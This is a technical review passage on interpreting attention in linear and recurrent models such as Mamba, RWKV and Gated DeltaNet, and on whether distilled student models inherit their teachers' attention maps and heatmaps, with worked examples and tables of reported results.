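Xu and colleagues added the gates to three existing linear designs and trained language models with 340 million parameters. The table shows average accuracy on three tasks that involve finding information in real documents.

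| Design | Without head softmax (%) | With head softmax (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 19.96 | 24.41 |
| Gated Linear Attention | 19.17 | 26.88 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 34.86 | 35.17 |
| Full attention, for comparison | 49.51 | – |

The results were uneven across tasks. Gated DeltaNet's accuracy rose from 3.6% to 89.4% when it had to find a long identifier hidden in 1,000 tokens of text, but fell from 67.8% to 57.0% when it had to find a number in 4,000 tokens. All three designs became better at predicting the next word. With head softmax, all three also scored slightly higher than full attention on one of the three document tasks, though their averages stayed well below full attention's.

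### Are sharper maps more faithful?

The papers that propose these repairs measure model performance, and some also measure entropy or show example maps, but they don't test whether the sharper maps are more faithful.

A flat map is faithful if the linear head mixes many values in similar proportions. The repairs change how the model computes its output, so they don't reveal a sharper pattern hidden in the original map.

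One experiment by Han and colleagues comes close to testing whether attention maps show which patches a model depends on. They compared softmax with InLine without its local term, and found that softmax put more weight on the patches around each token. They then blocked attention to the surrounding 7 × 7 patches, without retraining. Accuracy fell to 9.0% with softmax and 20.0% with InLine. When they blocked 49 random patches instead, accuracy was 71.1% and 69.5%, respectively. The model with more local maps did depend more on nearby patches, so both kinds of map gave the right impression at this coarse level. The experiment doesn't show whether either map ranks individual patches correctly.

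Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) reports that training for low attention entropy made attention-based explanations more faithful. Its models represent each agent in a coordinating group as a node in a network, so each attention weight concerns one agent's influence on another.

*CanopyFormer* (2026) describes a model that marks forest in aerial images. Extra training shifted its attention onto the forest and improved a measure of their alignment by a factor of 22. But the attention map was no more faithful after this training. When the researchers deleted patches in order of attention, neither the original map nor the new one ranked patches by how much the prediction depended on them.

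The bright first column also accounts for part of the low entropy of softmax maps in language models. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the average entropy in LLaMA-8B, a language model with softmax attention, is 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to attention spread evenly over about 3 and 14 tokens. A linear map may look flatter than its softmax counterpart only because it lacks that column, so comparisons of entropy, like those of map fidelity, should leave out the first token.

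## Can people read the attention hidden inside linear and recurrent models?

Researchers can reconstruct the implicit attention matrix of a linear attention layer, or of a layer in Mamba, a closely related recurrent design, but this requires the quadratic computation that the layer itself avoids. A common complaint about linear attention is that it leaves nothing to inspect. Treviso, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Attention Sparsity in Transformers*, write that linear methods make interpretation harder because they never compute the scores explicitly. Shirali and Narasimhan (2025), in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, raise the same problem for Mamba.

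### Unrolling a recurrence by hand

Mamba keeps a state, a small set of numbers that it updates at every token. In the simplest case the state h is a single number, and each token has one input value x:

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ xₜ

yₜ = cₜ hₜ

Here a sets how much of the old state remains, b sets how strongly the new token affects the state, and c sets how strongly the state affects the output y.

Suppose "Maria", "lost" and "her" have values of 10, 20 and 30, as before, and write with strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Let a be 0.9 at "lost" and 0.5 at "her", and let c be 1 throughout. The state starts at zero and changes as follows:

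- after "Maria": 1 × 10 = 10
- after "lost": 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 19
- after "her": 0.5 × 19 + 0.1 × 30 = 12.5

The model never computes a weight for "Maria". To find it, substitute each line into the next:

12.5 = (0.5 × 0.9 × 1) × 10 + (0.5 × 0.5) × 20 + 0.1 × 30

The multipliers of the three values are the row for "her". Doing the same for the other two tokens gives the whole matrix.

| | "Maria" | "lost" | "her" | Row total |
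|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria" | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| "lost" | 0.9 | 0.5 | – | 1.4 |
| "her" | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

"Maria" has 1.8 times the weight of "lost" in both of the last two rows. With only one number in the state, "her" can scale the weights of all earlier tokens up or down together, but it can't change their ratios. A state with several slots allows the ratios to change, because each slot can fade at its own rate and a later token can read the slots in different proportions.

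### The matrix inside Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled Mamba's full recurrence in the same way. Mamba runs a separate recurrence for each channel, meaning each entry of a token's vector. In one channel, the weight that token i gives to an earlier token j is

αᵢⱼ = Σₘ Cᵢ[m] · exp(A[m] · (Δⱼ₊₁ + … + Δᵢ)) · Δⱼ Bⱼ[m]

where m runs over the slots of the state. Cᵢ depends on the later token and acts like a query. Δⱼ Bⱼ depends on the earlier token and acts like a key. The exponential in the middle is the decay. A[m] is a learned negative number, and Δ is a positive number that the model computes afresh at each token. A large Δ makes a token write strongly and wipes out much of what came before it.

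A softmax score depends on the vectors of two tokens, but a Mamba weight also depends on every token between them. Ali and colleagues illustrate this with a counting task. Given 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, a single Mamba channel can output the length of the current run of ones (1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3), since a zero can clear the state. In a simplified setting with one number per token, they prove that one softmax head can't do this.

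The decay makes small weights in the matrix ambiguous. "Maria" may have a small weight in a late row because it was not relevant to the late token, or because a word in between erased it.

### Why these matrices are hard to read

The most obvious difficulty is the number of maps. The smallest Vision Mamba, a version of Mamba for images, has 384 channels per layer, while a transformer of similar size has three heads. Pitorro and Treviso (2025) point out in *LaTIM* that a Mamba language model with only 370 million parameters has 48 layers with 1,024 channels each. That makes at least 49,152 maps, about six times as many as in the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. For a text of 1,000 tokens, they would contain about 25 billion weights.

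The maps within a layer share a common pattern, because B and C are the same for all channels and only A and Δ vary. Mamba-2, the next version of the design, groups its channels into heads, and the channels in each head share one Δ. Its 2.7-billion-parameter model has 80 heads per layer, which is within the range of ordinary transformers.

The weights can also be negative, as in some of the repaired linear layers, because the entries of B and C don't have to be positive. Averaging over channels, the usual way to reduce thousands of maps to one, can therefore hide that the model uses a token. If "Maria" has a weight of 0.45 in one channel and −0.45 in another, the two average to zero.

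Since the rows don't add up to one, anyone drawing the matrix has to choose a scale. Ali and colleagues show Mamba and transformer maps side by side and find them similar. But they took the absolute values of the Mamba weights and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, while the transformer maps show softmax weights. Taking absolute values hides which weights are negative, and rescaling makes a map whose largest weight is 0.01 look as bright as one whose largest weight is 1. Ali and colleagues note that some columns look diffuse in the pictures but have little activity in practice.

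Shirali and Narasimhan applied the method to a network that judges how well two proteins fit together. They averaged the maps over all heads and layers and converted the result to z-scores, which give each weight's distance from the mean in standard deviations. A z-scored map has bright spots even if the original weights were nearly equal, so a bright spot shows only that a region's weights are high relative to the rest of that map.

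### Tests on images

Ali and colleagues tested the matrices on image classifiers. In these models, a special class token collects information for the decision, and its row in the matrix ranks the patches of the picture by relevance. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels, most relevant first, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly, so lower is better. Raw maps, averaged over layers, scored 17.3 for Mamba and 20.7 for a comparable transformer. In a second test, they compared the bright area of each map with the true outline of the object, and the overlap was 45.1% for Mamba and 36.9% for the transformer.

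The order reversed when Ali and colleagues used class-specific attribution, which combines the maps with gradients for a chosen class. The transformer's overlap rose to 60.6% and Mamba's to 54.2%, and the transformer also did better in the removal test, scoring 15.4 against Mamba's 16.6 (lower is better). The researchers adapted the Mamba version from a method designed for transformers, and they think it may need further adjustment.

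Ali and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from such scores that one model is more explainable than another, and their own results support the warning. They also removed the least relevant pixels first, which should keep accuracy high, but Mamba's raw maps scored only 34.0, against 40.8 for the transformer. Mamba thus scored lower whichever pixels were removed first. Ali and colleagues suggest that it may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower its accuracy whatever the map showed. The 17.3 may therefore reflect this sensitivity as much as the quality of the map.

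The overlap test has a different weakness. It measures plausibility, meaning whether the map highlights the object people would expect, so a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them would score badly even if its map were perfectly faithful. Averaged over the whole test set, patches near the class token also had more influence on that token, which fits a design whose weights decay with distance.

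### Adding the gate and the convolution

The matrix of Ali and colleagues describes only the recurrence, which is one part of a Mamba layer. Before the recurrence, a short convolution blends each token with the few tokens just before it, and an activation function called SiLU reshapes the result. After the recurrence, a gate multiplies each channel's output by a number computed from the current token. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, added these parts. They write each one as a matrix and multiply the four together:

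H = G · α · S · M

M is the convolution, S the activation, α the recurrence's own matrix and G the gate.

Suppose the convolution in the running example blends 0.7 of each token with 0.3 of the token before it. The recurrence gave the blended tokens weights of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.1. "Maria" is also part of the blend at "lost", so its full weight is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.39. The weights of "lost" and "her" become 0.205 and 0.07. If the gate at "her" is 0.5, it halves every weight in the row. The activation, omitted here, would also rescale each blended token.

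Wolf and colleagues repeated the image tests with the fuller matrix.

| Use of the map | Test | Transformer | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | 20.7 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| Raw | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | 40.8 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Raw | Overlap with the object, % | 36.9 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| Rollout | Most relevant removed first | 20.6 | 18.8 | 12.8 |
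| Rollout | Least relevant removed first | 43.5 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Rollout | Overlap with the object, % | 47.9 | 51.5 | 58.5 |
| Attribution | Most relevant removed first | 15.4 | 16.6 | 11.4 |
| Attribution | Least relevant removed first | 48.1 | 39.6 | 51.3 |
| Attribution | Overlap with the object, % | 60.6 | 54.2 | 62.5 |

The last two columns compare two different maps of the same kind of network. The fuller matrix did better in both directions of the removal test, so sensitivity to black patches can't explain the gain. This is good evidence that the recurrence-only maps left out something the classifier depended on.

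Wolf and colleagues then removed parts of the formula one at a time and measured the overlap for attribution. Leaving out the activation hardly mattered (62.4%). Leaving out the gate lowered the overlap to 55.8%, and leaving out the convolution lowered it to 50.6%. The recurrence alone gave 53.2%, which is higher than the map that lacked only the convolution, so including more of the formula doesn't necessarily improve the map.

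The same approach covers RWKV and Griffin, two other recurrent language models. In the version of RWKV that Wolf and colleagues analyse, an earlier token's weight depends on its key and its distance, and the layer divides by the sum of the weights. So before the gate, the weights in each row are positive and add up to one, as with softmax. In Griffin's recurrent layers, a token's weight is its write strength multiplied by the decays that follow it.

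Neither recurrence contains a query-like term, so within a channel every later token weights any two earlier tokens in the same ratio, apart from some blending of neighbouring tokens. The example with one number in the state had the same limit. A later token can change the relative influence of two earlier tokens only by opening the gates of some channels and closing those of others. One channel's map, however clear it looks, therefore can't show which earlier tokens were most relevant to a particular later token.

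Wolf and colleagues report that attribution on film reviews worked about as well for RWKV as for Mamba and the transformer BERT. They show example maps for Griffin.

### Language tasks

Wolf and colleagues also tested pretrained Mamba language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on school science questions. In one test, they started from a blank text and restored the most relevant words first, which should bring the answer back quickly. The score rose from about 0.92 with the recurrence-only matrix to about 0.94 with the fuller one. In the other, they deleted the least relevant words first, which should change the output little. The fuller matrix reduced the change by 10–13%. The caption for these results swaps whether higher or lower scores are better in each test, but the correct reading is clear from the test design. The gains are consistent, but small in the first test.

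Even the fuller matrix leaves out the size of the values, as a softmax map does. Pitorro and Treviso's method, LaTIM, calculates the vector that each earlier token adds to a layer's output, across all channels at once. In its simplest form, it uses the length of that vector as the weight, which reduces a layer's many maps to one without letting positive and negative weights cancel.

The researchers tested LaTIM on tasks where the right links are roughly known in advance. In the first, small models repeated a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should draw on its original or a close neighbour. The researchers scored each map by average precision, which is 1 if all the right links rank above all the wrong ones. For Mamba-2, the recurrence-only map scored 0.49 and LaTIM scored 0.86. For Mamba-1, the scores were 0.36 and 0.41, and a more elaborate version of LaTIM reached 0.47.

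For the second task, translation from German and French into English, Pitorro and Treviso compared each method's best layer with word alignments made by people or by a separate alignment tool. The error rate was 0.69–0.85 for recurrence-only maps and 0.35–0.52 for LaTIM. A translation model doesn't have to follow those alignments, so this test is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. They also didn't compare LaTIM with the unified formulation, so some of LaTIM's advantage may come from including the convolution and the gate.

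LaTIM also relies on an approximation. The convolution adds neighbouring tokens together before the activation, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. For inputs of 1 and −1, SiLU gives 0.73 and −0.27, which add up to 0.46, but SiLU of their sum, zero, is zero. Applying SiLU to each token separately therefore can't split the result between them exactly. The error grew with depth, from 0.21 in the first third of a 370-million-parameter model to 0.57 in the last. When Pitorro and Treviso removed the activation and trained the model further, the error disappeared and translation quality stayed almost the same (a COMET score of 83.3, against 83.4 originally). Developers could therefore make a Mamba model easier to analyse while losing little quality, at least on this task.

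### Cutting links in the matrix

A researcher can test the entries of an implicit matrix more directly by setting some of them to zero and letting the model continue. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, did this with 672 facts that all their models completed correctly, such as who owns Beats Music. They set the chosen entries to zero in nine consecutive layers at a time.

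Cutting the last token's links to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-late layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, as it did in GPT-2, a softmax model. The models therefore use the links that these entries describe. Cutting links to the first token affected GPT-2 but had little effect on the Mamba models, whose weights don't have to add up to one and so don't need a place for unused attention.

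Endy and colleagues also tried cutting the subject links in only some of the channels. Cutting them in the third of channels whose state fades most slowly had almost the same effect as cutting them in every channel, while cutting them in the fastest-fading third had almost none. Someone tracing a fact could therefore start with the slow channels.

An earlier paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), cast doubt on whether researchers could cut single links in Mamba. Mamba's convolution spans four tokens, so the three positions after "Maria" also carry information about "Maria", and the model could often still refer to a token after such a cut. Endy and colleagues reply that their simple version of the cut reproduces the results known from transformers. If a cut has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because the information may have passed through a neighbouring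 position, but this doesn't undermine the large drops they found.

When they cut the last token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, regardless of the model's initial confidence. They call this surprising and leave the explanation to later work. As with patching, the cut may have pushed the model into a state it never reaches in normal use.

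In Mamba models, Δ affects both the key-like term and the decay, and it is unusually high at boundaries such as the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested whether this pattern identifies the parts of a model that perform a task. In a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, they picked the roughly 5% of heads that reacted specifically to the start. Silencing those heads reduced the model's success at finding a hidden item from 30 out of 30 to zero.

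But a second set of heads, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, had at least as large an effect on the predictions just after the start. Changing Δ in Mamba-2 heads raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, which lowers the probability of the right next token by about 15%. Suppressing the same heads' output raised the loss by between 1.5 and 7.3 nats, and even 1.5 nats cuts that probability by more than three quarters. So the heads mattered, but mostly not through Δ, the signal the researchers had used to find them. In Mamba-1, where each channel has its own Δ, Δ was a better guide.

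### What sets the query in a mixed model

Reading only the softmax maps in a model that mixes linear and softmax layers misses part of how the model works, as Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) show in *Who Asks, Who Answers*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, which has three linear layers before each softmax layer, a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one word. A softmax layer just past the middle of the model looked up the answer, with 83% of its attention on the right pair.

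The three linear layers just before that map determined which pair it would highlight, so the map is not the complete explanation it appears to be. Zeng and colleagues replaced those layers' output at the last token with the output from a prompt that asked about a different word, leaving the list and the question unchanged. The model answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases, and the softmax map moved to the other pair. Replacing the output of any other group of linear layers at that position had no effect.

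Silencing the same three layers cut the softmax layer's attention on the right pair from 83% to 6%, but every answer was still correct because later softmax layers recovered the information. Someone looking only at the first softmax layer's map would have expected the model to fail. In a smaller model of the same family, which had less of this redundancy, accuracy fell to 13%.

An implicit matrix for the three linear layers might show how the last token picked up the word in the question. The interventions Zeng and colleagues describe act on the layers' output and state, so they don't test individual weights in such a matrix. The formulas above would also need to change, because Qwen3.5's linear layers use Gated DeltaNet, which fades old content and erases stored content that matches a new key. Unrolling still works, because the state is still a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, but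 the decay between two tokens becomes a product of matrices instead of single numbers. Pitorro and Treviso expect LaTIM to extend to DeltaNet layers, but they tested it only on Mamba.

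## Does a student that copies its teacher also inherit the teacher's explanations?

A sparse or linear student's attention map may be readable but not resemble that of its full-attention teacher. If the student trains only on the teacher's outputs, it can produce the same answers through different computations. Training on the teacher's attention maps can make the student's maps match almost exactly, but it doesn't guarantee that the student uses the attended information in the same way.

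Most of the evidence on output distillation comes from image classifiers and concerns heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture by how much it influences the answer. Grad-CAM, a common method, computes a heatmap from gradients at a late layer. Many of these classifiers are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and have no attention maps. The results therefore show what can happen to a teacher's explanations in general, but apply to attention maps only by analogy.

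### Students that learn from outputs alone

Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021), in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, found that output distillation didn't reliably pass on explanations. They distilled a convolutional network with 14.7 million parameters into one with 2.8 million, using small photographs in ten classes. They then explained both models' predictions with Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, the last two of which alter the input and record how the output changes. In their examples, the student and teacher relied on different parts of the same picture.

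They measured how much the important regions in the teacher's and student's explanations overlapped. For the ordinary student, the overlap was 68.3% with SHAP, 56.1% with Grad-CAM and 50.1% with LIME. They also built a student with a small extra network that imitates the teacher's SHAP explanations and feeds the result into the student's classifier. This student's scores were only slightly higher, at 70.5%, 62.0% and 54.4%, and it had 27% more parameters. The average squared difference between explanations improved by 0.001 for SHAP and Grad-CAM and did not improve for LIME. When 30 people judged which two of the three models had the most similar heatmaps, 18 chose the teacher and the new student.

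Alharbi and colleagues don't report how well the explanations of two separately trained copies of the teacher would agree. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the disagreement between student and teacher comes from distillation.

*Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Ojha, Li and Lee that did include such a comparison. It found that the Grad-CAM heatmaps of output-distilled students were closer to the teacher's than those of an independently trained model. The two findings are compatible, since training on a teacher's outputs can transfer part of its explanation but not all of it.

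Other claims of success have weaker evidence. *Explainable Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Medical Image Classification* (2025) concludes that a student mimics its teacher's focus on diseased tissue, but it bases this on comparing heatmaps by eye. Two heatmaps can both cover the lungs in a chest X-ray and still differ in the details that matter for a diagnosis.

### Training the student on the teacher's heatmaps

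Parchami-Araghi and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the two models' heatmaps. Their training loss is

loss = τ² KL(p_T‖p_S) + λ (1 − cos(E_T, E_S))

The first term is ordinary output distillation. It compares the teacher's class probabilities p_T with the student's p_S, after a temperature τ flattens both so that unlikely classes count for more. E_T and E_S are the teacher's and student's heatmaps for the class the teacher predicts, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when two heatmaps have the same pattern, even if one is brighter overall. For example, heatmaps of (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0) over three regions have no penalty, while (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.4.

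They call the result faithful distillation, where "faithful" means that the student is similar to its teacher. A student could therefore be faithful by copying a heatmap that misrepresents the teacher.

In one experiment, the teacher was a 34-layer convolutional network with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, and the student had 18 layers. Agreement between the two is the share of pictures that they put in the same class.

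| Training pictures per class | Accuracy, outputs only (%) | Accuracy with heatmaps (%) | Agreement, outputs only (%) | Agreement with heatmaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 61.7 |
| 200 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| All | 71.8 | 71.8 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

The heatmaps helped when there were few pictures but made almost no difference when there were many. Even with all the data, the student disagreed with its teacher on nearly one picture in five.

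The Waterbirds data gives a clearer test of whether a student and its teacher use the same evidence. In its training pictures, every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, so a model can classify them correctly using either the bird or the background. The teacher had already been trained to focus on the bird. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then tested the students on pictures with the backgrounds swapped.

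Four students of different designs, distilled from outputs alone, got only 20.5–27.5% of these pictures right. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so these students must have relied heavily on the background. With the heatmap term, accuracy rose to 32.2–37.8%, still below chance. The teacher got only 61.2% right. The students couldn't tell from its outputs on the training pictures which evidence it used, because both kinds of evidence led to the same label.

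Agreement with the teacher looks less alarming, at 55.5–59.0% without the heatmaps and 64.4–68.7% with them, partly because the teacher was itself wrong on 38.8% of the swapped pictures. A student that always followed the background would still agree with the teacher on those pictures.

A third experiment used two teachers. One had learned to keep its heatmap inside a box around the object, and the other had learned to make its heatmap cover the box well. The table gives a score for each property.

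| Model | Inside the box, first teacher | Inside the box, second teacher | Overlap with the box, first teacher | Overlap with the box, second teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.7 | 65.0 | 21.3 | 49.7 |
| Student, outputs only | 60.1 | 58.9 | 31.6 | 35.7 |
| Student with heatmaps | 71.1 | 60.3 | 24.8 | 45.7 |

A student trained without a teacher scored 50.0 and 29.0. Output distillation improved both scores, but the two output-distilled students were nearly alike even though their teachers differed. Output distillation seems to have improved the heatmaps in general but passed on little of the difference between the two teachers' heatmaps. The heatmap term passed on much more of that difference.

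The student can also be a vision transformer, which treats patches of a picture as tokens. With patches 16 pixels wide, its heatmap usually changes when the picture shifts by a few pixels and returns to nearly the same pattern after a shift of 16. A student trained with the heatmaps of a convolutional teacher followed the teacher's 4-pixel cycle instead, and its accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.3%. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues take this as a sign that the student learned a more similar function. They compared heatmaps computed for the whole network, so these may match even if the student's attention maps don't resemble the teacher's internal computation.

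### How much weight to give the teacher's outputs

Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, tested whether the settings of output distillation affect a student's heatmaps. They combined the error on the true labels with the divergence from the teacher's softened probabilities:

loss = (1 − α) · label error + α · T² · KL

The soft-label weight α sets the balance, and T is the temperature. The teacher had 152 layers and the student 34, both convolutional.

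They used two scores, mass and rank, to measure how well heatmaps matched the object's outline. Mass is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the outline. If the object contains n pixels, rank is the share of the heatmap's n brightest pixels that fall inside the outline. They calculated both scores for Grad-CAM, which gives a coarse heatmap, and for Guided Grad-CAM, which gives a finer one. The table shows percentage changes relative to the student before distillation, whose accuracy was 73.3%.

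| T | α | Accuracy (%) | Coarse Mass | Coarse Rank | Fine Mass | Fine Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 74.0 | +5.9 | −0.9 | −8.6 | +5.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 73.3 | −10.2 | −6.9 | −10.8 | −15.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 73.4 | −8.3 | −4.7 | −8.5 | −11.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 74.0 | +4.0 | +0.3 | −8.0 | +4.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 71.6 | −16.2 | −26.8 | −20.5 | −22.3 |

At a soft-label weight of 0.9, accuracy and all four scores fell. Fine Mass fell in every setting, even those that slightly improved accuracy. Czufarow and Babin conclude that distillation passes on the teacher's broad focus more readily than its pixel-level detail.

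They also conclude that temperature (T) matters much less than the soft-label weight (α), but their numbers don't support this. Raising T from 1 to 10 lowered coarse Mass and fine Rank by more than raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 did.

The study is small, with five settings of one teacher–student pair and 15 rounds of training for a student that had already learned the task. Its baselines also conflict, because the same undistilled student, with the same accuracy, has a coarse Mass of 0.0915 in one experiment and 0.063 in a second. A distilled student that scores about 0.083 therefore counts as a 32% improvement over the lower baseline, while one with nearly the same score counts as a 10% loss against the higher one. Fine Mass fell against both baselines, so that result is more reliable for this student. But fine Mass rose by about a third in a different convolutional student, EfficientNet-B0,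 so the drop isn't a general rule.

All these scores measure plausibility, because they compare heatmaps with the object's outline, not with the teacher's heatmaps. But the second experiment also lists the teacher's average scores, including a fine Mass of 0.339. Distillation lowered the student's fine Mass from 0.228 to 0.185, moving it further from the teacher's.

In one pair of vision transformers, by contrast, distillation brought all four of the small model's scores to within about 0.001 of the large teacher's, although they had started at roughly half or twice the teacher's values. The student's fine Mass fell from 0.069 to 0.032, matching the teacher's low score. The paper's discussion overlooks this drop and describes the transformer student as improving on every measure. If the result is repeatable, it would be the best evidence here that a student can learn its teacher's style of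 explanation from outputs alone. But the averages can match even when the heatmaps for individual pictures differ, and these are gradient heatmaps, not attention maps.

### Copying a map and learning to match it

A more direct approach is to give the student the teacher's attention maps. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, compared two ways to do this. Their teacher was a large vision transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads, trained without class labels to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The student had the same design but started with random parameters and was trained to classify pictures.

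In attention copy, both models process each picture, and the student uses the teacher's maps instead of calculating its own, so it needs the teacher even after training. The student learns everything else from the labels, including the value vectors that the maps weight.

In attention distillation, the student calculates its own maps, and training pulls them towards the teacher's:

loss = classification loss + λ · Σ H(teacher's row, student's row)

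H is the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so reducing one reduces the other by the same amount. DeepSeek trains its indexer on a similar target. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

| Training method | What the student receives | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Nothing | 83.0 |
| Attention copy, untrained teacher | Maps from random parameters | 72.7 |
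| Attention copy | The teacher's exact maps | 85.1 |
| Attention copy, teacher fine-tuned on labels | Exact maps suited to the task | 85.6 |
| Attention distillation | A target for its own maps | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning | All the teacher's parameters | 85.7 |

A student that received only the teacher's maps thus did as well as a model that inherited every parameter. The maps' content mattered, since maps from an untrained teacher made the student worse. Their fit to each picture also mattered. When Li and colleagues averaged the maps over many pictures and used that average for every one, accuracy was only 79.7%.

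They suggest that distillation beat copying because the student could depart from the teacher's maps where classification required it. The 85.6% result with the fine-tuned teacher's maps is consistent with this, because those maps had already adapted to the task.

A map that helps a student isn't necessarily a faithful explanation of the teacher, though. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) tests explanations by how much they help a student. Injecting a teacher's attention or attribution maps into a translation student brought its output closer to the teacher's by 20–30 BLEU points, a large gain on a standard measure of overlap between translations. The maps therefore contain information about what the teacher will write, but as in the guessing games with film reviews, such information can help predict an answer without showing what caused it.

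### How close the distilled maps come

Li and colleagues normally distilled only the first 18 of the 24 layers. The student's maps stayed close to the teacher's up to layer 18, but in the example maps for layer 24, the student looked very different from the teacher and resembled a model trained from scratch. Anyone who wants to read a student's map as a substitute for the teacher's therefore needs to know which layers were distilled.

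Distilling every layer slightly lowered accuracy in a comparison that used a weaker distillation penalty. Accuracy was 85.3% with 18 distilled layers, 85.5% with 21 and 85.1% with all 24. This teacher's last layers were used to reconstruct pictures, and a classifier may need different last layers.

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, measured how closely students' attention maps matched the teacher's for each head and layer in smaller vision transformers, using images the students hadn't trained on. He distilled every layer. The average KL divergence from the teacher's maps was 0.017 nats for distilled students, 1.65 for fine-tuned ones and 2.15 for those trained from scratch. No layer of any distilled student exceeded 0.042.

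The fine-tuned models started with the teacher's parameters, and so with its exact attention maps, but their final maps were about 97 times further from the teacher's than the distilled students' maps were. Nothing in the fine-tuning kept the maps from changing as the models learned to classify.

The small remaining difference in the distilled students was concentrated in the deepest layers, in the rows of the class token, which the model uses to make its prediction. People often plot these rows to see which parts of an image a vision transformer attends to, so an average over all rows can understate the difference in the rows that matter most to people reading the maps.

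*Attention Distillation* (Wang, Yang and van de Weijer, 2022) introduces AttnDistill, which distills attention only from the class token's row in the last layer. It also trains the student's final class-token vector to match the teacher's, after a learned conversion between their different sizes. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a student with a quarter of the teacher's parameters reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 79.4%. Adding attention targets for all the other layers lowered this to 78.7%, so in the most accurate version, most of the student's maps were not trained to match the teacher's.

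On an example picture, the KL divergence from the teacher's map was 0.023 with AttnDistill and between 0.043 and 0.082 with five other distillation methods. The direction of the difference makes sense, because only AttnDistill trained on this row. But the numbers come from one picture and from maps that combine all heads. The teacher in this example had six heads and the student three, so Wang and colleagues merged them before comparing:

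A = softmax((1/T) · Σ_h log a_h)

Here a_h is the row of one head, and T is 10. Merging heads this way flattens the map considerably. If three heads all had the softmax row from "Maria lost her" (0.51, 0.31 and 0.19), the merged row would be 0.38, 0.33 and 0.28. Its KL divergence from an even row is 0.007, compared with 0.078 before merging. The 0.023 from AttnDistill is therefore not comparable with Ponnock's 0.017, and individual heads may differ much more than the merged maps do.

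### Why equal maps don't imply equal computation

In attention copy, the student uses the teacher's exact attention weights, so its maps match the teacher's. This isn't enough to ensure that it inherits the teacher's explanations, because the student is still free to learn its own values for each head.

Suppose a picture shows a bird over water, each value is a single number, and a head in both the teacher and the student gives 0.7 of its weight to the bird and 0.3 to the water. If the teacher's values are 10 for the bird and 0 for the water, its output is 7, all from the bird. If the student's values are 0 and 10, its output is 3, all from the water. Both maps would show the same bright patch on the bird, but the student's map would mislead a reader about which evidence produced the output.

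The same freedom exists in every layer. The student can also learn different processing between attention layers, so its vectors may describe different features of the picture than the teacher's do by the time a later head mixes them. Attention rollout can't reveal the difference, because two models with identical maps have identical rollouts. If the two models give different answers to the same picture, no method that uses only the maps can explain why.

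In Li and colleagues' experiments, the same attention maps helped the teacher fill in missing patches and the student classify objects. So a map alone can't explain why the student chose a particular class.

Equal maps do impose some limits on the routes that information can take. When the attention weight between two tokens is close to zero, little content can move directly between them in either model, unless the value vector is very large. These limits may be why the maps help the student so much.

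Two models can also compute the same thing with different attention maps. Li and colleagues give an example with two heads that together average a whole picture. In one model, the heads cover the top and bottom halves, and in another they cover the left and right halves. If each head halves its values, both models produce the same combined output, even though no head in one matches a head in the other. Low map fidelity therefore doesn't prove that the student computes something different from its teacher.

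### Does the student relearn the teacher anyway?

A student can learn values and features that differ from its teacher's, but it might still end up with the same ones. The maps contain a lot of information, about 15 million weights per picture in the large model, and perhaps only one set of features works well with them. Li and colleagues looked for signs that the student ends up with its teacher's features.

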